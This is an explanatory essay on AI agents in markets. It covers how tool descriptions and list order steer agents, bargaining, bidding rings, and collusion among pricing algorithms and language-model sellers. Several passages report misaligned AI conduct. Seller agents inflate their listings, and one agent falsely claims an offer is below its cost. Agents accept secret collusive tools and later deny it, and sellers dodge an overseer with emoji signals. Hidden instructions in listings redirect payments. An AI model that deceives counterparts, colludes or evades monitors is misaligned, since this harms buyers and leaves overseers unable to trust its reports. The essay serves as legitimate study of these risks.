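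Trusted hardware is a processor that runs a program in a protected area and signs a statement of what it ran. The buyer can then verify which model produced an answer. If the program that counts tokens also runs there, the buyer can verify the count without seeing the hidden text. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Token Inflation* that audits based on the provider's own evidence cannot establish a token count, and that buyers need proof from trusted hardware, a cryptographic proof, or a repeat run by an outsider. The provider has to buy suitable processors and run every request on them, and the buyer has to trust their manufacturer. Trusted hardware also would not stop a provider from running the $1 mode when the 25-cent mode would have served the user better, because the signed statement would confirm only that the provider did the work it billed for.

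## How AI agents choose tools and sellers, and how the choice is steered

Audits and trusted hardware check a seller's work after the buyer has chosen that seller. An AI agent chooses a seller mostly by reading text, and sellers write most of that text.

An agent that needs, for example, the sales rank of a product on Amazon searches a directory of tools and gets a list of candidates. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual protocols show a model only each tool's name, its description and the inputs it accepts. The agent compares these entries and calls one of the tools. If the seller is a business with its own agent, that agent also answers questions and proposes a price, and the two agents may bargain before the buyer pays. The operator decides which candidates appear, in what order and in what format, but the seller's text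 can influence every step up to the payment.

### One tool under two descriptions

Faghih and colleagues tested how much a tool's description affects whether a model chooses it. They took 258 requests that each needed one tool, gave the model two copies of that tool, and edited the description of one copy. They ran every request with the copies in both orders. When they added one sentence that praised the tool and urged the model to use it, GPT-4.1 correctly called the edited copy in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. With several edits combined, both models used the edited copy more than 11 times as often as the original.

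Other edits worked only on some models. Mentioning a famous company or person increased use by up to 44% with GPT-4.1 but by at most 6% with Qwen, so a vendor benefits from knowing which model its buyers use.

The buyers in this experiment lost nothing, because both copies did the same work. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested whether praise containing no checkable facts can also get agents to choose a worse tool. When two tools were equivalent, praise raised the praised tool's share of choices from 53% to 96% with GPT-5.4-nano and from 47% to 90% with GPT-5.4-mini. On types of tasks that Wang had held back until the analysis was final, praise still added 35 and 31 percentage points, respectively.

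Neither model picked a praised tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when a praised tool's numeric limit was too small for the job, nano picked it in 51% of trials, up from 16% without praise, and mini in 21%, up from zero. In one task that involved a 300-megabyte file, nano chose a praised tool with a 5-megabyte limit over a tool with a 2-gigabyte limit in 80% of trials, up from half without praise.

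Nano and mini are small models, and Wang's evidence on other models is weaker. In an exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a listing with sales copy over a neutral one 68% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 did so 95% of the time. However, the sales copy also hinted at extra capabilities.

Wang describes the vendors' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each vendor gains by adding praise, whatever the others do. Once they all add it, their shares are equal again and each has paid for the writing.

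The order of the listings also affects which one a model picks. When Wang's two listings were identical, both models picked the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second 79% of the time. But for nano, position made no difference when one tool clearly could not do the job. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) found a similar pattern when 28 models chose between hotels that differed in price and quality. Five small models took the first option 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to price and quality, though their preferences differed so much that the average price they paid on the same tasks ranged from $247 to $393. For most models, then, position mostly matters when the options seem equally good, so its effect depends on whether sellers' descriptions make one option look better.

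### Sellers that rewrite their own listings

Competing sellers can produce such ties without planning to. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested ten tools for Amazon data and ten for Instagram data from the Apify store, a marketplace for such tools. They ran each tool on 30 products or accounts to see which of 360 questions it could answer. On Amazon, the best tool answered 92% of the questions and four tools answered none.

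Each tool then got a seller agent, which could rewrite its tool's description every round. The agent saw one real output from its tool, all the current descriptions, and how often buyers had picked each tool. The researchers instructed it to get picked more often and did not mention honesty. They repeated the experiment with five seller models. The buyers, two commercial coding agents (Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol), saw only the descriptions.

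With every seller model, sellers came to promise more kinds of data in their tool descriptions, including some that the tools usually failed to return. Four of the models exaggerated mildly, averaging at most 0.8 claims per final description that the seller's own evidence contradicted, and buyers succeeded as often as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average was 4.7 on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, and sellers copied one another until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart by their descriptions. Buyers then chose by position in the list. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where a random choice succeeds 28% of the time, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram, where a random choice succeeds 35% of the time.

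A more careful buyer could have done little better, because the text no longer contained the information it needed. But the experiment made descriptions unusually important. Buyers saw no vendor names or usage counts, and each question started a new session, so a buyer could not know which tools had failed it before. Tang and colleagues removed these clues to isolate the effect of the text.

Buyers also rewarded honest quality less. In seven of the ten markets (five seller models on each of two platforms), the best tool's share of choices fell by at least ten percentage points, even though buyers in most of these markets switched to other tools that worked.

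### The first offer to arrive

When sellers can answer questions, a buyer's agent must decide how long to keep looking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 invented restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating, and an order missing any of them was worth nothing. The customer's agent could search, send messages, receive offers and pay. Its score was the value of the order minus the price.

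When the market gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit to customers. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. In one restaurant market, as the list grew from three businesses to 100, the total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate its ability. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

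All the models strongly preferred the first offer they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never taking the third. This gave the fastest seller a roughly 10- to 30-fold advantage. In some settings, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. If a restaurant that charges $14 and replies in one second beats one that charges $11 and replies in five, sellers will invest in faster replies instead of lower prices.

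This test may not support Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that better offers lose if they arrive late. They describe the businesses in their companion test of list order as identical. If the offers were identical too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. The losses with longer lists are better evidence of harm, though they could also come from poor choices about which businesses to contact.

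The researchers also let businesses put false awards, invented reviews or warnings about rivals in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, paid the dishonest businesses more often, and instructions hidden in a description often redirected all of these models' payments.

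Later studies tested related habits instead of repeating the first-offer test on newer models. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a selling agent pursued the buyer who opened at $10.50, slightly above the rest, and never approached another who could have paid $40.11. After training, the agent tested all three buyers before settling on one. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a market also influenced the opening offers of agents on the other side, although the rules did not link the two. The preference for early offers may therefore be partly a habit that training can change.

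### Knowing the other side's limit

A buyer's agent usually has to know the most its owner would pay, but the owner may lose money if the seller's agent learns that figure. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in markets that differed only in what each agent knew about the others.

In the double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price for one unit. The software paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask, and trading stopped at the first pair that didn't meet this condition. Under coarse disclosure, each agent knew its own value or cost and how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. Under full disclosure, agents also knew everyone's exact values and costs. The table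 shows how much of the maximum possible gain five of the models achieved when copies of the same model played every role.

| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash, did worse with full disclosure. The agents still ended up in the right pairs, which could have produced over 99% of the possible gain, but many pairs failed to trade because the seller asked for more than the buyer offered.

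Suppose a slot is worth $90 to a buyer and costs the seller $40. If neither knows the other's exact figure, the seller might ask $55 and the buyer might bid $75, and they trade at $65. If each knows the other's figure, the seller asks $80 because the buyer could pay up to $90, and the buyer bids $50 because the seller could accept $40. They don't trade, and the $50 gain is lost. Each side does best by matching the other's price, so any price from $40 to $90 would suit both if they could agree on it in advance, but they can't when each submits a single sealed price.

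The losses were largest where even the last worthwhile trade offered a large gain, because both sides had more to fight over. Where that gain was small, full disclosure helped several models complete more trades. Full disclosure also lowered the total gain in all six pairings of different models that the researchers tried, by 4.9 to 14.6 points.

All the models ran with low reasoning effort, and they might price more cautiously with more. The researchers also chose the markets to cover particular conditions, so the size of the loss would differ in other markets. The direction of the effect is still clear for this kind of auction, because the same models played the same markets and only the information changed.

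Full disclosure did less harm when agents could make counteroffers. When one buyer and one seller exchanged six messages, full disclosure improved results for seven of the ten models, judged by whether the agents reached a deal and how evenly they split the gain. With only two messages, the first agent makes the only offer, and exact information lets it demand nearly all of the gain. Under full disclosure, GPT-5.1 sellers that moved first took 97.3% of the gain, up from 68.8% under coarse disclosure. When the buyer moved first, the sellers got 0.4%.

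Agents can also mislead each other in conversation. In one negotiation without disclosure, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4, and GPT-5.1 valued it at 26.6. When GPT-5.1 offered 25, Sonnet replied that this was below its cost, although it had correctly calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private notes. GPT-5.1, in its own notes, then treated the claim as evidence of a higher cost. Sonnet later refused 26, and both sides lost a profitable deal.

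### Stronger and weaker agents

If the two sides use different models, the side with the stronger model may get a better price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they would buy and sell, and each employee got a budget of $100. Their agents then listed items and bargained on Slack for a week without consulting the employees. In the binding run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

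Anthropic ran four versions of the market. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. In these mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

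People with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for deals made by Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Telling agents to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices.

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and some asked their agents to be nice, so the market was friendlier than most. The price estimates also cover only completed deals, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities. But because assignment was random, the model probably caused much of the difference.

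The other side of each deal lost whatever a stronger agent gained on price, so these gains don't show that stronger agents made the market as a whole more valuable. The four versions produced 782 deals, an average of about 196 each. The version with real goods, where every agent was Opus, produced slightly fewer than the average.

### What better models and better listings change

Stronger models are less likely to follow list position blindly or believe an invented award. Using a stronger model didn't help in the sealed auction, where Claude Opus 5.5 lost far more from full disclosure than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. It also didn't help buyers when all the sellers had written the same description. In bargaining, a stronger model helps its owner, partly at the other party's expense.

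A simple software check can prevent some errors without a better model. In 13 of 180 negotiations in which it lacked exact information, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have cost it money. In 11 of those 13, it had recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation. The experiment's software blocked all 13 attempts, and a marketplace or an agent's owner could enforce a spending limit in the same way.

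Listings can also present facts in a way that makes them easier to compare. When Wang moved numerical limits from the prose into separate fields and removed the praise, GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49%. With the fields added but the praise kept, it did so 75% of the time. For GPT-5.4-mini, only removing the praise helped. In the exploratory tests, a "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models, while a warning in the agent's instructions affected only one model.

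But sellers can exaggerate in a listing's fields as easily as in its free text. Tang and colleagues needed only 300 runs per platform to learn what ten tools actually returned, and an operator could publish the results of such tests beside each listing. The agoric design included a similar rating service, which bought from sellers as an ordinary customer. The operator would have to repeat the tests as tools changed and keep sellers from recognising when they were being tested.

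Shuffling the list gives every seller an equal chance of the best position, but it doesn't help a buyer whose agent picks by position. Similarly, a market could hold all offers until a deadline and show them together, so that sellers gain nothing by replying fast. The buyer would have to wait, and its agent would still have to compare the offers.

Erdogan and colleagues also tested bargaining through a mediator. Two agents with different goods to exchange each had a private value for every item. The mediator, a third agent told to maximise their combined gain, proposed a trade that either could refuse. When given the exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum with all four models tested. Giving the same values to the two bargainers produced less total gain than giving them only rankings. The mediator had no stake in the result, but a commercial operator in that position would know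 the most each buyer would pay and the least each seller would accept, and could keep part of the difference.

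## Collusion among bidders and sellers

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who suppress their own competition. Suppose Arden, Birch and Cole value a block of GPU time at $10, $8 and $3, and the provider sells it in a second-price auction. If Arden and Birch form a ring in which Arden pays Birch to stay out, the auction price falls from $8 to $3, so any payment to Birch of less than $5 leaves them both better off.

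Birch gains nothing by breaking the deal. Arden is still bidding $10, so to win, Birch would have to bid more than that and pay $10 for something worth $8 to it. But in a first-price auction, Arden saves money only by lowering its own bid, say to $3.01. Birch can then bid $3.02 and make $4.98. Arden could prevent this by bidding just over $8 or by paying Birch almost $5 to keep the deal, but either would use up the ring's whole gain.

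Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, call it common wisdom that second-price and rising-price auctions are highly susceptible to rings. They show that susceptibility also depends on details such as how bidders register and what the auctioneer reveals during the sale. Some choices completely prevent certain kinds of collusion, while others unintentionally help a ring. A reserve price also limits how much a ring can save. With a reserve of $7, Arden and Birch would save $1 instead of $5.

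### How repetition replaces an agreement

A bidding ring needs an agreement and often payments between its members. Competitors who meet repeatedly can collude without either, because each can punish the other later for cutting its price.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market with two sellers. With profits multiplied by 100, each seller earns 22.3 per round when both charge the competitive price and 33.8 when both charge the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit. A seller that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price can earn about 41.2 in that round.

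Suppose each seller charges the monopoly price until the other cuts its price, then returns to the competitive price for good. Let *C* be the profit per round from colluding, *D* the profit from one round of undercutting and *N* the competitive profit. Let *δ* be the weight a seller gives to next round's profit relative to this round's. Colluding forever is worth *C*/(1 − *δ*), and undercutting now is worth *D* + *δN*/(1 − *δ*). Colluding pays if

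*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*)

In this market the threshold is (41.2 − 33.8)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.39. A seller that changes its price every day values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so it easily meets the threshold. The threshold rises if sellers can hide price cuts for several rounds, because a cheating seller then earns the larger profit in each of those rounds before the punishment starts.

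The threshold also rises when demand is temporarily high. If profits double for one round, undercutting gains 14.8 instead of 7.4, while the loss from later punishment stays the same, so *δ* must be at least 0.56. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, notes theoretical models in which better demand forecasts encourage firms to cheat on a cartel for this reason. Pricing software that improves these forecasts can therefore weaken collusion as well as support it.

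### Pricing programs that learned to punish

The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' experiment were Q-learning programs. Each program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given both sellers' prices in the last round. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random. After each round, it uses the profit it earned to update the estimate for the price it charged. Nobody programmed the sellers to collude, and they could not send each other messages.

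After training, the two pricing programs earned profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in the next round, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the total profit of the program that made it in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% to 4%.

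When the researchers forced only a small price cut, both programs cut their prices further before returning to the old level. Punishment would produce that pattern, but simple price matching would not. The researchers also removed the conditions that punishment requires. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish, and their profits stayed close to the competitive level. With *δ* at 0.35, below the threshold, the programs captured only 16% of the possible gain from collusion.

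These checks matter because a high price can also result from poor learning. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in reserving "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Other researchers use a wider definition, which counts any learning program that reaches prices above the competitive level without being designed to.

### Why learned bids fell in first-price auctions

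Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, tested simpler Q-learning programs in auctions with two bidders. Each bidder valued the item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The programs kept no record of past auctions beyond their estimates of what each bid was worth, so they could not learn to punish particular bids. The researchers ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. Under second-price rules, both programs ended up bidding 0.95. Under first-price rules, the seller received an average of 0.24.

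Suppose both programs bid 0.20 in a first-price auction for an item worth 1 to each of them. Each wins half the time and earns an average of 0.40 per auction. One of them tries 0.25, wins every time and earns 0.75. The other now earns nothing and starts trying other bids. The winner has no reason to bid much higher, because each increase cuts its profit, so when the two next settle on the same bid, it is likely to be a low one, such as 0.30. At that bid each earns 0.35, which is less than the 0.40 they recorded at 0.20, so their bids drift back down.

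In a second-price auction, a program that raises its bid above its rival's 0.20 earns 0.80 whether it bids 0.25 or 0.90, so it has no incentive to return to low bids. Even when the researchers started both programs at low bids, second-price bids returned to the competitive level, provided the programs experimented enough. When the researchers added an artificial push towards lower bids, bids ended up below the competitive level in both auction formats, which supports this explanation.

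This is the reverse of what happens with a ring. A ring works in a second-price auction because Arden's high bid stays in place and deters Birch. The two programs have the same value and no agreement about who should win, so they can keep the price low only if both bid low. In a second-price auction, low bids deter nobody, since either program can win every sale at the low price by bidding higher. The better format therefore depends on whether the operator is more worried about bidders who make deals or bidders who learn separately. If learning agents can pay one another, as in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, the second-price auction is again vulnerable to collusion, as it is with a ring.

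Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that bidding in first-price auctions became competitive when the auctioneer told bidders the lowest bid that would have won. A program can use this information to calculate what each of its possible bids would have earned. Once its rival bids 0.30, the program calculates that 0.20 would earn nothing and stops returning to that bid. Google began giving advertisers the same information when it switched its display advertising auctions to first-price rules in 2019. The learning agents that Kolumbus and Nisan studied also had this information, which helps explain why their first-price auctions reached competitive prices.

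### How far the simulations carry over

Critics' objection that these programs learn too slowly to matter is much stronger for hourly markets than for fast ones. In one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That would be 97 years in a market that clears every hour, as Mirage did, but ten days in one that clears every second. The programs also began raising their prices well before they settled, and advertisers already take part in thousands of auctions a day.

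Another objection is that competitors could exploit such a program. Calvano and colleagues found that competitors could gain little this way after training, because each program was already close to its best response. They left open whether a competitor could exploit a program that was still learning.

The simulated markets are also simple. The sellers faced the same opponents throughout each session, and most sessions had only two sellers. Collusion fell from 85% of the possible gain with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. Random changes in demand also reduced it, to between 70% and 80%. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders had equal, fixed values, but real automated bidders often don't know their competitors' values or even how many competitors they have, according to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*.

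Some evidence comes from real markets. Banchio and Skrzypacz cite a study that found higher margins among petrol retailers after they adopted pricing algorithms. Higher margins are consistent with learned collusion, but they do not show how the algorithms produced them.

### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 rounds, an agent received its cost, the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. Its task was to maximise long-run profit. The researchers did not mention collusion or tell it that its competitor was a computer, and the agents could not exchange messages.

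The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should protect profits, and it produced profits close to the monopoly level. The other stated that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and it led to lower prices that were still well above the competitive level. In February 2026 the researchers reran the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

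| Sellers | Average price | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, reminded that undercutting sells more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, also told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, told to protect profits | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.8 |

The much more capable GPT-5.2 colluded less than GPT-4 did with the same instructions, but it still captured about 43% of the possible gain from collusion.

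To test whether fear of a price war kept prices up, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by an average of 0.039, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Notes about undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount, so the agents' written plans affect what they charge.

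The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker. With the profit-focused instructions, a competitor's price cut of 10 cents was associated with an agent's cut of only about 1 cent in the next round. This estimate comes from ordinary price changes during the runs, whereas Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut and measured what it cost the seller that made it.

Under the patience condition, an agent that cares less about the future should undercut more. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profit, it made almost no difference to its prices, and its plans mentioned price wars more often. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that patient agents sustained high prices while short-sighted ones charged much less. The results may differ because Fish and colleagues still told GPT-4 to maximise profit over many rounds.

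*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also found that pairing models of different sizes did little to prevent high prices. A simple instruction to avoid collusion did prevent them, but it pushed patient agents' prices to about 29% below the competitive level. Agents can also keep prices high without charging the same price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them.

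Fish and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction. After each round, they told the agents what bid would have been enough to win, feedback that had made the Q-learning programs competitive. When reminded that higher bids win more often, the agents bid almost the item's full value. When reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, they each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, leaving the seller about 77%. This feedback is therefore not a reliable remedy when language models do the bidding, although the test had only 12 runs of each version and used a 2023 model.

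### Sellers that can send messages

In Fish and colleagues' experiments, agents reached high prices spontaneously. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) gave sellers an opportunity to coordinate. Five buyers valued each unit of metal at $100, and five sellers had a cost of $80, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. All ten were language-model agents, and each could trade one unit per round for 30 rounds. In most conditions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The sellers' instructions did not suggest using these messages to fix prices.

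The researchers then added two kinds of pressure. In some sessions, a message from the "CEO" threatened to decommission sellers that did not keep healthy profit margins. In others, an overseer agent read the sellers' messages, and the instructions warned that colluding sellers would lose their licence. If the overseer found clear collusion, the software limited all further messages to five characters.

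The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 sellers. The last column is total profit divided by the average margin, which gives only a rough estimate of the number of trades, out of a possible 150.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
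| Messages and CEO's threat | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and threat | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers that could send messages coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but they sold less and earned less in total. The difference in profit may be due to chance, because the margins of error overlap. If the estimates are roughly right, though, the sellers' attempt to collude failed to raise their profits, and its main harm was lost trades. Each trade was worth $20 to the buyer and seller together, so the drop from 79 trades to 43 destroyed about $720 of value.

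The overseer reduced prices, but had almost no effect when the CEO's threat was also present. The CEO also said that management was scoring sellers on their average price, which gave each seller a reason to hold out for more even without colluding, so the result does not prove that the threat increased collusion.

The choice of model mattered less than the threat. In a separate comparison, the average price was $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and $89.37 with a mix of the two. Claude sellers were more willing to lower their prices to make a trade. Both models date from early 2025.

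### Offering agents a way to collude

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would accept a collusive tool when offered one. The tool was either a private channel to one other player or a set of secret hints for two players. The agents played a bluffing card game and a game about sharing a natural resource; neither was a market. An agent could refuse the tool, and it worked only if the agent's chosen partner also accepted.

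Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools, a private channel and hints, at least 98% of the time, even though the offer described them as secret and unfair to other players. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when the offer left out the word "unfair" and other hostile language, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49% of the time.

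The researchers repeated the test in the card game with four newer models. The table shows how often each accepted, out of 50 offers.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

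These are the newest models in any of the collusion experiments described here, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. They often refused an openly unfair offer, but someone organising a ring would have no reason to describe the offer as unfair. Accepting a private channel in a card game is also less serious than fixing prices, so these rates do not measure how often the models would join a real cartel.

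The experiment shows that the tools can do harm. When four small open models played the card game, players who shared a private channel stopped challenging each other's bluffs, and their average score rose from 10 points per game to 32. One unwilling partner can prevent this. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97% of cases. Claude refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's attempted alliances went ahead.

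Once agents have begun to collude, removing the original incentive may not stop them. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that began colluding under a reward continued after it ended, even when the researchers told them it had ended. When one partner was replaced, the other still tended to collude. With the reward still in place, the remaining agent and its new partners colluded again, even when the new partners used different models. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but it often continued when part of the memory was left.

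### Finding collusion in prices and messages

An operator can look for prices that stay high and close together, competitors that take turns winning, or losing bids that are always slightly too low, but each of these can have an innocent explanation. Similar bids are especially weak evidence of collusion when the bidders use the same model. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value whatever the payment rule. Three companies that each value a slot at $40 and use GPT-4o might therefore all bid between $33 and $35. The price would be too low, and the seller would lose revenue as it would to a weak bidding ring, even though the companies had no agreement and none had taken the others into account.

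A bidder's reactions to its competitors are more informative than its bids alone. An agent that underbids by habit will bid the same against any opponent, while a colluding agent should respond when a partner stops cooperating. An investigator has to wait for that to happen with a human trader, but can restore a software agent to an earlier state, change only the competitor's last price, and compare the results over many repetitions. This test requires access to the agent, its instructions and its memory, which a market operator usually does not have.

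Collusion may be hard to detect from market data alone. A 1-cent reaction to a 10-cent price cut, as in Fish and colleagues' experiment, would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in cost and demand. Calvano and colleagues call such detection notoriously difficult, though they add that sufficiently rich data might make it possible.

Agents' messages become harder to interpret once the agents know that somebody is reading them. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, after the overseer limited sellers' messages to five characters, some sellers used a downward arrow or an emoji to signal what to do with prices. One GPT-4.1 seller planned a message that would sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". A filter that searches for agreements would miss such a message.

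An agent's written reasoning may not reveal collusion either. Fish and colleagues collected 88,419 sentences from the plans of their GPT-4 agents, and only 239 contained "price war" or "pricing war", although prices were well above the competitive level. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), as cited in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), argues that monitoring the reasoning of pricing agents cannot detect collusion. A colluding agent can honestly write that it is keeping its price steady to protect profits, and an innocent seller might write the same thing.

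Asking agents whether they collude is also unreliable. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no. Zeng and Rudzicz asked agents that had accepted a secret tool whether they had done so. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time when the observer could see only the agent's own report, but almost never when the observer could check the record. It usually denied having accepted fair tools as well, so the denials were not always an attempt to hide collusion. They still show that operators should rely on their own logs rather than on what agents report.

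### Parallel prices and the law

Competition law mostly targets agreements. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two sellers who independently match each other's high prices have not made an agreement, even if customers pay as much as they would under a cartel. To prove an agreement, a prosecutor needs evidence beyond the matching prices, such as messages between the sellers or an arrangement to share pricing software.

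Arden's payment to Birch is a clear case of collusion because the two agreed to suppress bidding. Some of Agrawal and colleagues' sellers proposed prices to one another, which is close to traditional price fixing. The main legal uncertainty in that second case is whether a company is responsible for an agreement its agent made without instructions. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment are the hardest case, because they communicated only through their prices and a company could use such an agent without knowing that it avoids competition.

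A law firm quoted by Fish and colleagues warns businesses not to adopt a pricing tool on the understanding that competitors will also use it and that it will help stabilise prices. Two companies that happen to choose the same model have no such understanding.

Antitrust enforcers have begun to ask what companies know about their systems. Daniel Glad, an official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", and that a company cannot have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. Such statements put pressure on companies to test their agents, but they do not make parallel pricing illegal.

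A law against high parallel prices would have to distinguish collusion from ordinary responses to the same costs and demand. It could also discourage useful software. Fisher reports evidence that pricing algorithms can make rents respond faster to market conditions, which may lower rents in a downturn. A ban on instructions that encourage collusion would not have covered the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment, which were told only to pursue long-run profit.

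## Price swings and crashes

Colluding sellers hold prices too steady, but prices can also fail to settle, even when nobody coordinates or attacks the market. When many programs look for the cheapest or least busy machine, they can send the load back and forth between machines indefinitely.

### The machine that was idle a moment ago

Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg published a model of this in 1988, in the same book as the agoric papers. Programs choose between two resources, here machines A and B, and no central scheduler assigns the work. Each program reconsiders its choice from time to time, using information that may be wrong or out of date. The share of programs on machine A changes at the rate

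d*f*/d*t* = *α*(*ρ* − *f*)

Here *f* is the share of programs now on A, and the other 1 − *f* are on B. Each program reconsiders at rate *α*, for example twice a minute, and when it does, it prefers A with probability *ρ*. If *ρ* is larger than *f*, more programs move to A than leave it.

Old information matters because *ρ* depends on the loads that programs see, which may be several minutes out of date. Programs also make mistakes, which the model represents by

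*ρ* = ½ [1 + erf((*G* − *H*)/(2*σ*))]

*G* is the benefit of using A at the reported loads, *H* is the benefit of using B, and *σ* is the size of the programs' errors. The function erf rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Almost every program picks the machine that looked better when *σ* is tiny, but the programs split about evenly when it is very large.

Suppose 100 programs share two identical machines, A and B, and 30 of them start on A. Each minute, some of the programs check an accurate report of the loads one minute earlier and go to the machine that was less busy. The table shows the number of programs on A, rounded to whole numbers.

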